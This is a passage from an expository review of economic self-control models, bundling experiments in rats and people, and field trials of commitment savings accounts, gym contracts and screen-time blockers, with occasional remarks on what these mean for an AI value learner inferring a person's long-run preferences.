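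Fudenberg and Levine use this model to explain why people handle money differently depending on where it is. Someone who withdraws spending money ahead of time can choose the amount before temptation begins, and in the model saves as much as someone with no self-control problem. But unexpected cash goes to the short-run self, who spends all of it if the sum is small. The same idea helps explain why people turn down small gambles so often that, if they were as cautious about large ones, they would refuse some extremely good offers. They can reasonably be more cautious about small gambles if they treat small winnings as spending money and large winnings as part of their lifetime wealth.

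People also give in more easily when their minds are busy, for instance when they are trying to remember a long number. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that the cost of self-control is *convex*, meaning that each further bit of restraint costs more than the last. In the lunch example, suppose that the cost is half the square of the gap in temptation. Refusing the burger then costs ½ × 2² = 2, as before, and she eats the salad. Now the restaurant adds a dessert with u = −1 and v = 4. Choosing the salad costs 8, which leaves 5 − 8 = −3. Choosing the burger costs 2, which leaves 0, and the dessert is worth −1. She switches from the salad to the burger because of a dessert that she doesn't eat. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula rules out this switch, and so does any value learner built on the assumption that a person ranks two options the same way whatever else is available.

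*Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) fixes a flaw in the game. The short-run self cares only about the current period, so inserting an empty period between a decision and its reward can sharply change the prediction. The paper fixes this by letting the short-run self care somewhat about the near future. It also adds a mental resource that self-control uses up, so restraint is harder for someone who has recently used a lot of it.

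### A principal who has to ask

In these models, the far-sighted party knows everything that the short-sighted one does. Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo dropped this assumption in 2008. They borrowed from the economics of firms, in which a *principal*, such as an owner, depends on an *agent*, such as a manager, who knows more about the business but has different aims. In their model of the brain, the agent cares only about the present, while the principal is far-sighted but can't feel how rewarding anything is, as the agent can. As Ainslie summarises the model, the principal can learn what the options are worth only by delegating to the agent, which may mislead it.

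Suppose tonight's party could be dull or the best of the year. A principal who bans all parties will miss the good ones, but an agent who is free to decide will go to every one. Brocas and Carrillo's solution is a rule that the agent must work more today to consume more today. If going out requires three hours of work first, the agent will do the work only for a party that is worth it, so the principal can learn from the agent's choice whether the party is good. The purpose of this rule is to extract information, unlike Ainslie's personal rules, which protect a person's confidence.

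### The fear of learning that one is weak

In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) build on Ainslie's idea that people treat a present choice as a test case, and ask why a single lapse should be such bad news. They suggest that people don't know how strong their own will is. People find out while a craving lasts, but afterwards they can't recall how strong the craving felt, so they judge themselves by what they did.

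A runner's weekend, with made-up numbers, illustrates the model. Each morning the runner can stay in bed, which is worth 2 immediately, or set out. Setting out and turning back halfway is worth 3. Finishing is worth 10, minus 3 for the discomfort of the second half. Considered calmly, setting out is always better than staying in bed. But in the morning, the immediate comfort of bed feels worth 5. Setting out is worth 7 to a strong-willed runner, who will finish, and 3 to a weak-willed one, who will turn back. The runner therefore sets out only if they think there is at least a 50 percent chance that they are strong-willed.

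Halfway round, the discomfort feels like 4 to a strong-willed runner and 7.5 to a weak-willed one. Finishing brings 7 more than turning back, so the strong-willed runner finishes, and the weak-willed one would turn back if Saturday were the only day. But a runner who remembers on Sunday that they turned back on Saturday will know they are weak-willed and stay in bed, which is worth 1 less than another half-finished run. If they are certain to remember, finishing on Saturday is worth 8 in total, more than the 7.5 of discomfort they feel, so even the weak-willed runner finishes. If the chance of remembering is below one half, the weak-willed runner turns back.

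This solves a problem that Ainslie's account left open: knowing which gym visit will be the last removes the reason to make any of them. The runner also knows that Sunday is the last day, but still has a reason to finish on Saturday because they don't know their own type. Bénabou and Tirole considered modelling willpower as an endlessly repeated game instead, but rejected this because such games have infinitely many possible outcomes, and because a person could talk themselves out of any punishment they had planned for a lapse.

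Bénabou and Tirole think that diaries and separate envelopes of cash work because they make lapses harder to forget, even though they don't stop anyone from doing anything. Outside control, by contrast, can keep people from learning about their will. If a runner begins with only 40 percent confidence and a coach forces them to finish on Saturday, they learn nothing about their will and stay in bed on Sunday, when there is no coach. With these numbers and a perfect memory for lapses, a runner who was free on Saturday would have a 40 percent chance of setting out on Sunday. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that outside control helps people with very little confidence, harms those with a moderate amount, and makes no difference to those with plenty.

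The same fear can make people too strict. Suppose that on one day in ten the runner is ill, and the discomfort of finishing is 8. Finishing brings a benefit of only 7 over turning back, so turning back is better even on a calm view. Mid-run, the discomfort feels like 10.7 to a strong-willed runner. But turning back would look like weakness and keep them in bed on Sunday, when setting out would be worth 6.6 to them (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3) and staying in bed only 2, a difference of 4.6. Finishing is therefore worth 7 + 4.6 = 11.6, which is more than the discomfort, so they run while ill. An observer who tried to infer this runner's discount rate might miss their fear of neglecting the future and conclude that they cared too much about it.

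In the example, a strong-willed runner who starts with less than about 56 percent confidence can't avoid this. With more confidence, it depends on how the runner would interpret turning back. If they would accept illness as an excuse, their confidence survives and they can turn back. If they would take any lapse as proof of weakness, they still have to run. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish four rules that a person might end up with:

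| Rule | Strong-willed person | Weak-willed person |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Resists only when it is easy | Always gives in |
| Flexible | Resists only when it is easy | Resists only when it is easy |
| Bright line | Always resists | Resists only when it is easy |
| Compulsive | Always resists | Always gives in |

The compulsive rule's strictness makes the strong-willed person suffer without helping the weak-willed one. Such a rule becomes more likely when people can't tell good excuses from bad ones afterwards. The weak-willed then exploit the doubt and give in more often, while the strong-willed demand more proof from themselves. Bénabou and Tirole apply this to misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, and suggest that someone with anorexia would typically be better off if she could forget about controlling her weight.

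An experiment by Kivetz and Simonson gives them some support. It offered people a choice of prizes in a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value, and explained that they would only have spent the cash on things like rent. When the alternative to cash was credit towards groceries, 92 percent took the cash. This is good evidence that some people expect to be too hard on themselves, but it doesn't show that doubts about their willpower are the reason.

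### Ainslie's objections and the economists' reply

Ainslie argues that most economic models avoid the case he most wants to explain, in which someone attends directly to a temptation and still refuses it. In some, the person removes the temptation beforehand or directs attention away from it before it becomes strong. Others give the far-sighted party a source of motivation separate from the rewards at stake. He can't see what stops Fudenberg and Levine's short-run self from taking control of its own wishes, or what enforces the rules that Brocas and Carrillo's principal sets.

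Ainslie's best evidence concerns effort. If the effort of resisting a temptation grows with its strength, strong temptations should always be hard to refuse. But people who are confident of keeping a rule often refuse them easily, like the smokers who feel no urge on the Sabbath. Gul and Pesendorfer could give cigarettes a lower v on Saturdays, but that wouldn't explain why the urge disappears. Ainslie compares willpower in their model to fighting an enemy, and in his own to deterring one, which may take no fighting at all.

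Ainslie also doubts that the planner and the doer are two fixed parties. Someone who plans revenge on a rival acts as a doer in relation to their long-term friendships, but as a planner in relation to the urge to strike too soon. The evidence from brain scans has also weakened. Fudenberg and Levine cited a 2004 study that linked impulsive choices and long-term planning to different regions of the brain, but Ainslie points to later studies which found that all the regions involved in valuing rewards respond to delayed rewards and discount them at the same rate.

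Gul and Pesendorfer deserve more credit than Ainslie gives them. In their 2002 paper, "transferring resources" between periods means saving money, but Ainslie reads it as setting aside willpower for later. The woman at lunch considers both meals and picks the one with the higher u + v, which is close to the open-eyed choice that Ainslie asks for. Gul and Pesendorfer don't explain why u has any influence at lunchtime, or why it has more influence in some people than in others.

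Bénabou and Tirole come closest to satisfying Ainslie, since they accept most of his account of personal rules. His only complaint is that their explanation is roundabout. They start from β-δ discounting, so they have to assume faulty memory to explain why people need to predict their own behavior at all, whereas he thinks hyperbolic discount curves explain that need directly.

The economists' main reply is that a theory should predict what will happen, which Ainslie admits his own can't do from a person's prior incentives alone. Fudenberg and Levine grant that a theory allowing several outcomes may describe some situations well, but they consider a single prediction an advantage when it fits the facts equally well. Brown (2008), in *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory*, argues that psychological theories must make specific predictions for economists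 to use them, and notes that estimates of β are around 0.6 in both the laboratory and the field.

Gul and Pesendorfer make the same complaint about successive selves who discount by the β-δ formula. If such selves play a game with no fixed end, almost any pattern of saving can be an equilibrium. A person with a lower β may even save more than one with a higher β, so savings data can hardly count against the theory. Economists tolerate so many possible equilibria when the players are different people who can't coordinate. Gul and Pesendorfer see no excuse for them within one person, whose present self can surely communicate with the self of a moment later. Ainslie would answer that people do get stuck in bad patterns that they can see clearly.

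The models also differ in ways that data can test. In a simple economy where everyone discounts by the β-δ formula, people hold either only assets that they can sell at any time or only assets that they can't. Anyone who still has some ready money can offset locking up the rest, so locking up a little achieves nothing. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, every dollar locked away reduces temptation, even for someone who would have saved it anyway. Most people with a house or a pension also have a bank account, which fits Gul and Pesendorfer's theory better, though people keep ready money for many other reasons.

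Ainslie thinks his theory may still be useful for predicting what large groups will do, just as we can predict that water will flow downhill without knowing the path of any single molecule. This is a reasonable defence for a policymaker's purposes, but it is less help to an AI system that has to infer one user's values. Definite models don't entirely avoid the problem either. Once Bénabou and Tirole allow for excuses, the same person can end up with as many as three different patterns of behaviour, depending on how they interpret their own lapses.

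### What counts as doing well

Economists who model a person as a series of selves have to decide whose interests matter. Many judge a policy by the preferences the person had at the start, before any temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer object that this standard can recommend a high cigarette tax that smokers would vote against, for the sake of an earlier self who is "long dead". A stricter standard requires a policy to benefit every self, but it can reject a tax that the person would gladly have accepted in advance.

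Their own standard is that people are better off with whatever they choose at the time. If a smoker would accept a tax before craving a cigarette, the tax is an improvement when the government proposes it then. It may not be an improvement if the government proposes it during the craving and the smoker refuses. This standard makes claims about welfare testable, because a refusal proves them wrong. But it also means that giving in to temptation is, by definition, never a mistake, and many smokers would say that it is.

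All these models can explain why someone would be better off with no burger on the menu, but they define the gain differently.

| Model | What counts as the person's welfare | What a tempting option can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doer | The planner's valuation of all the doers' utilities | Overspending, or the guilt that prevents it |
| Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation preferences | Whatever the person chooses at the time, including their choice of menu | The strain of resisting, or a worse choice |
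| Bénabou and Pycia's contest | The expected commitment utility, u, of what the person ends up choosing | The risk of giving in; the effort of the contest doesn't count |
| Fudenberg and Levine's dual selves | The discounted sum of the short-run selves' utilities, minus the cost of control | The cost of control, or the later benefits lost by giving in |
| Brocas and Carrillo's principal and agent | The principal's valuation of every period | Too much present pleasure, or good opportunities lost to a strict rule |
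| Bénabou and Tirole's self-reputation | What the person would want before temptation distorts their view | Lapses, lost confidence, or needless strictness |

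## Laboratory tests of bundled choices and self-prediction

Ainslie's theory of willpower as a bargain among successive selves includes two claims that experimenters can test separately. The first is that people become more patient when they choose for a series of occasions at once. The second is that they also become more patient when they choose for one occasion at a time, if they see the present choice as a test case for later ones. The second claim is closer to everyday willpower, because someone who turns down a drink tonight can still accept one tomorrow.

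In 2001 the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello devised an experiment that addresses both claims. As Ainslie describes it, they first used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum that each student would prefer to a larger, later one. They then offered the student this pair of rewards on five occasions several days apart. A "free" group expected to choose separately each time. A "forced" group chose once for all five occasions. A "suggested" group also expected to choose separately, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was "the best indication" of what they would choose the other times.

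Many more students chose the larger-later reward in the forced group than in the free group, and the suggested group fell in between. The experimenters found the same pattern with slices of pizza. However, *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) points out that the suggestion had a statistically significant effect for food but not for money. According to *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018), the experimenters also promised to contact the free and suggested groups again for their later choices but never did. The experiment therefore didn't test whether students in those groups who waited once would have kept waiting.

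### Choosing for a whole series

Rats presumably don't treat a lever press as evidence about their own character, so any effect of bundling on them supports only the first claim. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) let eight rats choose between two levers. One delivered sugar water immediately, in an amount that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres. The other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. Each press produced one delivery in half of the 72 sessions and three deliveries, in six-second cycles, in the other half. In the three-delivery sessions, the rat couldn't switch levers until the third cycle was over.

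Bundling should raise the immediate reward that a hyperbolic discounter requires. For example, a discounter with k = 1/3 per second values the delayed 150 at 75, so a single immediate reward of 75 is equally attractive. With three deliveries, the larger rewards arrive after 3, 9 and 15 seconds and are together worth 150 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6) = 137.5. The smaller ones arrive after 0, 6 and 12 seconds, so their weights sum to 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 = 1.53. The immediate lever must now deliver about 90 each time to be as attractive. An exponential discounter would require the same amount with one delivery or three.

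The rats chose the delayed lever more often when each press counted three times. The difference appeared when the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, where neither lever was the obvious choice. It was strong in the first half of the experiment (p < 0.001) and weaker in the second (p = 0.03). The rats took about 55 rewards per session in either condition before they were full, so a difference in hunger is an unlikely explanation.

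In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of Reward Bundling on Male Rats' Preference for Larger–Later Food Rewards*, Stein, Smits and colleagues (2013) gave different groups of rats one, three or nine rewards per choice. Only the group given nine was significantly more patient than the others, so the experiment did not reproduce the earlier effect of bundling three rewards.

Another rat experiment, *Effects of multiple delayed rewards on delay discounting* (2003), tested whether the value of several rewards is the sum of their separate hyperbolic values, as Ainslie assumes. The sum fitted the data well overall, but a second reward that came 8 or 16 seconds after the choice added less than the formula predicted, and one that came within 4 seconds added more. This is a difficulty for Ainslie's theory, which relies on distant rewards to outweigh a more immediate temptation.

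Stein and Madden tested the idea online with 252 American adults, who imagined choosing between $500 now and $1,000 later. A program adjusted the delay until the two options seemed about equally good. Participants also chose between two series of payments, for which the program split each sum into three or nine equal instalments. In earlier experiments, a series was worth more money in total than a single reward. Because people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, the larger total could have produced what looked like an effect of bundling. Stein and Madden avoided this problem by keeping the totals fixed.

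The table shows the average delay people would accept, excluding 30 who failed attention checks. The right-hand column gives the delay a hyperbolic discounter who would wait 266 days for a single payment would accept. An exponential discounter would accept 266 days in every row.

| Instalments | Delay accepted | Hyperbolic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days | 407 days |
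| 9 | 715 days | 653 days |

On average, the predictions closely matched the results, but individuals varied too much for Stein and Madden to call them equivalent. A bigger worry is that the money was imaginary. With a delay of 715 days, the last of the nine instalments would arrive more than 17 years later, and some people may have just compared $1,000 with $500.

Bundling also works for losses. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, recruited 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, and asked half about receiving money and half about losing it. Both groups gave delayed sums more weight when the sums came in a series, and the effect was larger for losses. A series of nine instalments did not have a significantly greater effect than a series of three. The researchers suggest that programmes for smokers could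 stress the accumulating harms of smoking more than the benefits of quitting. But the participants answered questions about hypothetical money, so the results may not apply to choices made while craving a cigarette.

The first claim is therefore fairly well supported, in two species and with both real and imaginary rewards. The results don't establish that discounting is purely hyperbolic, since the β-δ model also predicts that bundling will help when δ is close enough to 1. They also don't demonstrate willpower, because a person who settles all the later choices with one decision has committed in advance, much as people do when they accept the commitment offers that researchers have tested outside the laboratory.

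### When later choices stay free

When people can still choose freely later, seeing today's choice as one of many could even make them less patient, if it reminds them that they can be patient next time. If Ainslie is right, believing that today's choice predicts the later ones should remove this excuse.

*The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 30 regular smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. On four occasions, two weeks apart, the students chose between a smaller sum of real money sooner and a larger sum later. The experimenters again used free, suggested and forced groups, but this time the students actually made the later choices and received what they chose. Smokers chose the larger, later sum more often when the experimenters forced them to choose for the whole series, and also when the experimenters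 only suggested that each choice was part of a series. The smokers' preference for waiting also grew with experience. Non-smokers showed neither effect.

Hofmeyr and colleagues had predicted that non-smokers would benefit less, reasoning that non-smokers already tend to see such choices as part of a series. That may be right, but the non-smokers' results would also fit if the suggestion had no effect on most people, and even an ordinary group of students had responded to forcing in Kirby and Guastello's experiment. The sample was also small, with thirty smokers divided among three conditions, or about ten in each.

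According to Ainslie, the experimenters told the students they would choose "from four to six times", so at the fourth choice no student knew it was the last. This helps because, as the gym example showed, a person who reasons perfectly and knows which occasion is the last has no incentive to hold out on any earlier one. The students could in principle still have reasoned this way from the maximum of six, but few are likely to have done so.

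*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, counted four bundling experiments, three of which had positive results. It says that suggesting bundling worked in both Kirby and Guastello's study and Hofmeyr's. This overstates the findings, because the result for money was weak in the first study and the suggestion had no effect on non-smokers in the second.

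Ainslie and the philosopher and economist Don Ross, who had both worked on the smoking study, later joined a team that criticized how it measured students' starting preferences. The procedure had adjusted each offer to the student's previous answers, which gave students no clear incentive to answer truthfully. Ainslie and colleagues reported the team's own experiment in 2018. In it, 230 students at Georgia State University each made 70 choices between a smaller sum, from $10 to $300, and a larger one 28 days later. Dice determined which choice counted for real money, and sums of $100 or more then had only a one in ten chance of being paid.

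Some groups chose for a single date, while others saw the same choice for two or three dates, 35 days apart, side by side on the screen. In the forced groups, students had to pick the same option for every date. In the free groups, students could take the smaller sum today and the larger one next time, as a hyperbolic discounter who considered each date separately would often want to do. But they chose the larger sum about as often for today as for the later dates.

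Ainslie and colleagues then estimated the share of choices that fitted an exponential curve better than a hyperbolic one. The share was 29.5 percent when students chose for a single date and 73.7 percent when they chose for a series, and it was higher with three dates than with two. The team concluded that students had bundled their choices without anyone forcing them to.

These students became more consistent, but it is less clear that they became more patient. Within each type of discounting, the estimated discount rates if anything rose slightly. But a shift towards exponential choices could itself mean more waiting, since across the whole experiment exponential choices implied a discount rate of 64 percent a year, and hyperbolic ones a rate of 576 percent over a delay of one day.

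The more serious problem for the second claim is that students made every choice in one sitting. They could choose differently for different dates, but could not change their minds when a later date arrived. They therefore settled the later choices while those temptations were still five or ten weeks away, and did not need to predict their own behavior. The layout may also have encouraged them to give matching answers along a row.

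The evidence for the second claim is much weaker than the evidence for the first. The only evidence is that an instruction made students more patient about pizza and a small group of smokers more patient about money, and it had no clear effect on the other students who chose money.

### Do people discount hyperbolically?

Both claims presuppose that people don't already discount exponentially, and the 2018 experiment gives mixed evidence on this. When Ainslie and colleagues pooled all their groups, an exponential curve fitted an estimated 53 percent of choices better. That figure includes the students who chose for a series, so it understates how often people choose hyperbolically when they face one decision at a time. But even among students who chose for a single date, the β-δ model gave a β of 0.97. This means that delay, apart from its length, reduced a reward's value by only 3 percent,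 compared with about 40 percent in the estimates that Brown cites.

Part of the explanation may be that the rewards were money. Even the "immediate" sums arrived through PayPal later the same day, and hardly anyone enjoys money the moment it arrives. Economists also increasingly correct for each extra dollar being worth slightly less than the last. Someone who won't wait for $110 instead of $100 may not be very impatient, because the extra $10 means less to them than the first $10 did. Ainslie and colleagues still found some hyperbolic choices among their students after making this correction, but they acknowledge that field experiments with Danish adults did not find any.

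Other evidence for hyperbolic discounting may be weaker than it looks. In *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, a doctoral thesis on the same experiment, Schuhr objects that many of the classic studies used hypothetical rewards, and that rounding numbers can make people appear to discount less steeply at longer delays when they don't. Averaging across people can also make discounting look hyperbolic when no individual discounts that way. Suppose that everyone discounts exponentially, as e⁻ʳᵗ, but that the rate r varies from person to person, following an exponential distribution with mean k. The average weight on a reward at delay t is then exactly 1/(1 + kt), which is a hyperbola.

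The bundling experiments help with this last problem. If everyone discounted exponentially, splitting both options into matching instalments would not change anyone's choices, or the average. Stein and Madden's participants accepted much longer delays under the split format, so unless the format confused them, many were not discounting exponentially.

Ainslie replies that adults have learned to be patient. He points out that measured discount rates vary widely, with prudence about money at the most patient end. The same adults can be far less patient when the reward is immediate comfort, such as relief from boredom or an unpleasant noise.

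The 2018 results make this reply more plausible, since just presenting choices as a series greatly increased the share that looked exponential. A person's exponential choices therefore don't prove that they have no temptation to overcome, but they don't prove that there is a hidden hyperbolic curve either. Ainslie and colleagues deliberately take no side on whether it exists. No student in their experiment chose under both arrangements, so it couldn't show whether the people who discount most hyperbolically also change most when they choose for a series.

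After Stein and colleagues trained rats with bundles of nine rewards, the rats were more patient than before, even when each choice brought a single reward. This supports the idea that experience can teach patience. But rats presumably learn it without following personal rules or predicting their own behaviour, so people might too.

### Why self-prediction is hard to test

On Ainslie's account, the suggestion works by changing what people expect of themselves. A simpler possibility is that they take it as a hint about what the experimenter wants. A student who hears that this choice is "the best indication" of all the others may decide that the patient answer is the sensible one and give it without predicting any later choices. Ainslie and colleagues raise this objection against Kirby and Guastello, who in effect presented the hypothesis to the students as fact. Schuhr thinks the statement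 is probably false, and economists avoid misleading the people they study, though he doesn't accuse Kirby and Guastello of deliberate deception.

Experimenters can't solve this problem by asking people what they were thinking. Ainslie reports that people usually need thought experiments to describe their choices as test cases, and he says that the best evidence for his theory "may simply be its parsimony" compared with its rivals. Asking people to predict their next four choices could also change the result, because the prediction may prompt them to treat the first choice as a test.

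A better experiment might adapt Monterosso's story about the smoker and the angel. Before the first choice, a lottery would settle all the later rewards for some participants, and the experimenters would tell them the outcome. The other participants would make their later choices themselves. The experimenters would not tell either group that one choice predicts another. If Ainslie is right, the lottery group should be less patient, because their present choice could no longer affect what they expect of themselves.

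Even a clear result in the laboratory might not apply when more is at stake. A student who gives in during an experiment loses some confidence about a few more small payments, while recovering alcoholics who take a drink may lose confidence that they can stay sober for years. If self-prediction matters mainly when the stakes are that high, an experiment with small sums could miss its effect. Clinics are a more natural place to look, but when Stein and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2022, they knew of no clinical trial that had tested the suggestion on smokers trying to quit.

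## Field trials of commitment devices and AI helpers

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly studied self-control by offering people commitment devices that pay nothing extra. Field trials show that these devices often change behaviour, but they also give strong reasons to doubt that people sign up because they foresee their own preference reversals. Economists have often taken demand for the devices as proof of this foresight. If they were right, a value learner could treat signing up as the clearest available statement of what a person's long-run self wants.

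### A savings account that stays shut

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a small rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 of them an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or a balance they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one. One comparison group got a visit encouraging them to save more in their existing accounts, and another got no visit.

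Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 percent) opened the account. After twelve months, average savings in the group chosen for the offer had grown by 411 pesos more than among clients who got no visit. That is only about $8, but it was 81 percent of the average client's starting balance. A minority of savers must have produced most of the gain, because about half of the 202 never deposited anything beyond the opening 100 pesos. Compared with clients who had only been encouraged to save, the average gain was 288 pesos, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A clearer difference was that clients in the offer group were 5.6 percentage points more likely than the encouraged clients to have increased their savings at all.

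Within the year, 110 of the trial's accounts with a chosen date matured, and the clients left the money in 109 of them for another term. This may suggest that these clients were satisfied and didn't regret the commitment, but many of the accounts may have held only the opening deposit of $2, which few people would go to the bank to withdraw.

Ashraf and colleagues also tried to find out who wanted the account. Before the offer, they asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums of money now and in one month, and then between sums in six months and in seven. Women who were impatient about the near choice but patient about the distant one were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, as the theory of sophisticated agents predicts. But men who answered the same way were only 4.6 points more likely to open it, a difference that could easily be chance. Answers to similar questions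 about rice and ice cream did not significantly predict take-up.

Some women may have wanted protection from their husbands more than from their later selves. Innovations for Poverty Action, which ran the trial, reports in its summary *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when the bank offered them the account. Ashraf and colleagues looked for signs of this motive and found mixed evidence. As evidence against it, single women were, if anything, more likely than married women to open an account, and wives hold the money in 84 percent of households in the region. But most single women there live with their extended families, who may also make claims on their savings. An observer who saw only that a woman had locked up her money could not tell whether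 she was protecting it from her later self or from her family.

### Contracts to exercise more and to exercise less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested what demand for commitment means at a gym in the American Midwest. They asked 1,248 members to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional option could never pay more than the certain one, so the only good reason to choose it was to give oneself an incentive to exercise. With the 12-visit threshold, 49 percent of members chose it, compared with 64 percent for 8 visits and 32 percent for 16.

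The researchers also gave the 12-visit contract to some members at random, and it raised attendance by 3.5 visits over the four weeks among those who had said they wanted it. Many earlier researchers stopped after finding high demand and a large effect, and concluded that people know their weaknesses and benefit from commitment devices.

Carrera and colleagues also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only to members who went to the gym 11 times or fewer. Depending on the threshold, 27 to 34 percent of members accepted a contract to exercise less. Nearly half of the people who took a contract to go more also took the contract to go less at the same threshold when asked about it in a separate question.

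Wanting to go less can make sense. A compulsive exerciser, like the runner in Bénabou and Tirole's model who runs while ill, might welcome a reason to stay at home. But nobody has a self-control problem that both contracts would solve. The researchers would put only one of a member's answers into effect, chosen at random. A member who accepted both contracts was bound to fail one of them however often they went, which neither their long-run self nor their short-run self would want.

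The demand for "fewer visits" contracts is not explained by inattention, by confusion, or by people accepting a limit they already expected to meet. The members were highly numerate, and only 3.5 percent failed an attention check. Excluding everyone who failed a check or picked an obviously worse option lowered demand from 31 percent to 30 percent. Members who expected to make many visits thought they would succeed under the "more visits" contract and fail under the "fewer visits" one, which suggests they had not misread "fewer" as "more". Members who expected to exceed the "fewer visits" limit by two or even four visits were nearly as likely to accept that contract as everyone else.

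Carrera and colleagues think that many people misjudge what such a contract is worth to them, or feel some pressure to accept a new offer. If a contract is a bad deal for almost everybody, mistakes are much more likely to increase its take-up than to reduce it. Take-up can therefore be substantial even when nobody wants commitment. Suppose that half the members refuse both contracts and the other half choose at random. Each contract will attract 25 percent of members, and half of those who take one will also take the other. The members in the trial were not choosing purely at random, because the contracts to go more often were more popular at the lower thresholds and appealed most to people who already went often.

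Just over half of those who took a contract to go to the gym more refused the one to go less, and some of them may have wanted exactly what they chose. To check, Carrera and colleagues measured the wish to change one's own behaviour in another way. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value a $1 rise in the payment per visit at about $8. If they value it at $10, the extra $2 suggests that they want the payment partly because it will make them go more. On average, members would pay $1.78 for each additional visit they expected a payment to induce, so as a group they did want their later selves to exercise more. But the people who showed this wish most strongly were barely more likely to take the contract to go more, and the researchers found no positive link even among those who took only that contract.

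An experiment within the trial supports the same conclusion. The researchers showed some members their own past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. On average, members forecast 11.5 visits in four weeks without any payment and made 7.2. The information lowered their forecasts and increased the amount they would pay to change their own behaviour. But demand for commitment contracts fell by 8 percentage points, presumably because members now realised that they might miss the target and lose the $80. Demand should have risen if the contracts appealed to people who understand their weaknesses.

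This is a serious problem for a value learner. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, a preference for a smaller menu reveals temptation, provided that people rank menus accurately. Here a learner that trusted each choice of contract would have to conclude that hundreds of gym members had both a settled wish to go more and a settled wish to go less. It would learn little even from the members whose choices made sense, because taking the contract was such a poor guide to who wanted help. It would learn more by asking people to forecast their behavior, comparing the forecasts with what they do, and finding out how much they would pay to bring the two closer together.

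### When the promise is too weak

About 35 percent of the members who wanted and received the 12-visit contract missed the target, which would cost the average person who took it $28. Carrera and colleagues estimate that each visit was worth $9.66 in later health, so the extra 3.5 visits were worth about $34, but going also took effort. Using a model that included all these effects, they estimated an average loss of $18.69 for each person who took the contract. Offering everyone a subsidy of $1.90 a visit would have increased total attendance by the same amount, with much more benefit for the effort involved.

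These figures measure the contract's value by the members' long-run preferences. In their weaker moments, members would presumably have liked the contract even less, so it probably served neither self well on average. The comparison with the subsidy is more open to dispute because it counts the later health benefits in full. Carrera and colleagues say that other economists have challenged that standard, and attendance records cannot show whether the self who signed or the self who stayed at home was right about exercise.

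A person who partly understands their own weakness is especially likely to choose a commitment that is too weak to work. Carrera and colleagues estimate that gym members had an average β of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. Suppose a visit takes effort worth 9 and brings a later benefit of 10. The member expects that benefit to feel like 8.4 when the time comes, so they agree to a fine of 1 for not going, which seems more than enough. The benefit actually feels like 5.5, so only a fine above 3.5 would work, and the member stays home and pays the fine.

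In the trial reported in John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020), researchers offered low-income people a savings account with regular instalments and let them choose both their own plan and their own penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose a good deal, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they had set their penalties too low. Judged by its average effect alone, the account would have looked like a success, even though it probably harmed most of the people who chose it.

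Demand also depends heavily on whose money is at risk. Carrera and colleagues gathered take-up rates from 33 studies of commitment contracts, and their averages are below. The studies cover very different people and products, which may explain part of the difference.

| Kind of contract | Own money at stake | Experimenters' money or goods at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for missing the target | 22% | 47% |
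| Removal of an option | 42% | 63% |

Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a contract in which smokers deposited their own money and lost it if they failed to quit. Eleven percent accepted, the lowest rate among the penalty contracts. A smoker who refuses may not want to quit, may wrongly believe they can quit unaided, or may know that they would lose the deposit. Inferring from the 89 percent who refused that most smokers were content to smoke would be the same mistake as taking every gym contract at face value.

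A trial with data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, which Carrera and colleagues discuss, is more encouraging about commitment contracts. At first, the workers' choices of contract were only loosely related to their self-control problems. After repeated experience with the contracts, the workers who took them were more often the ones whose behaviour was inconsistent over time. People may therefore need experience with a commitment before their choice of it is very informative. Carrera and colleagues also accept that larger stakes might make people choose more carefully and that a better contract might help. Commitment products vary, which makes it difficult to judge them as a group. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, reviewed twelve evaluations of 21 commitment savings products and found no single design that suited everyone.

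### Screens and restrictions that people can undo

Software can restrict people's behavior in much finer detail than a bank can. An app can block a website for an hour, hide recommended videos, or make someone type a string of digits before opening a game. Many people want this kind of help. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites figures in which people trying to resist television or social media report failing 76 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for smoking and for alcohol.

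Strict restrictions reduce screen time more than weak ones, but they also drive people to abandon the software. Users of HabitLab, a research tool for testing restrictions of different difficulty, tended to start with hard ones and gradually move to easier ones, but kept hoping to return to the hard ones. This is much like a preference reversal repeated over many weeks, in which people always plan to be strict again soon. Users may also have been learning sensibly from experience, since blockers often get in the way of legitimate work and people find that out only by using them. One computer user told the developers of another tool about having to switch off a blocker to study English on YouTube, then getting distracted and wasting more time. The drift towards easier settings alone can't show which explanation is right.

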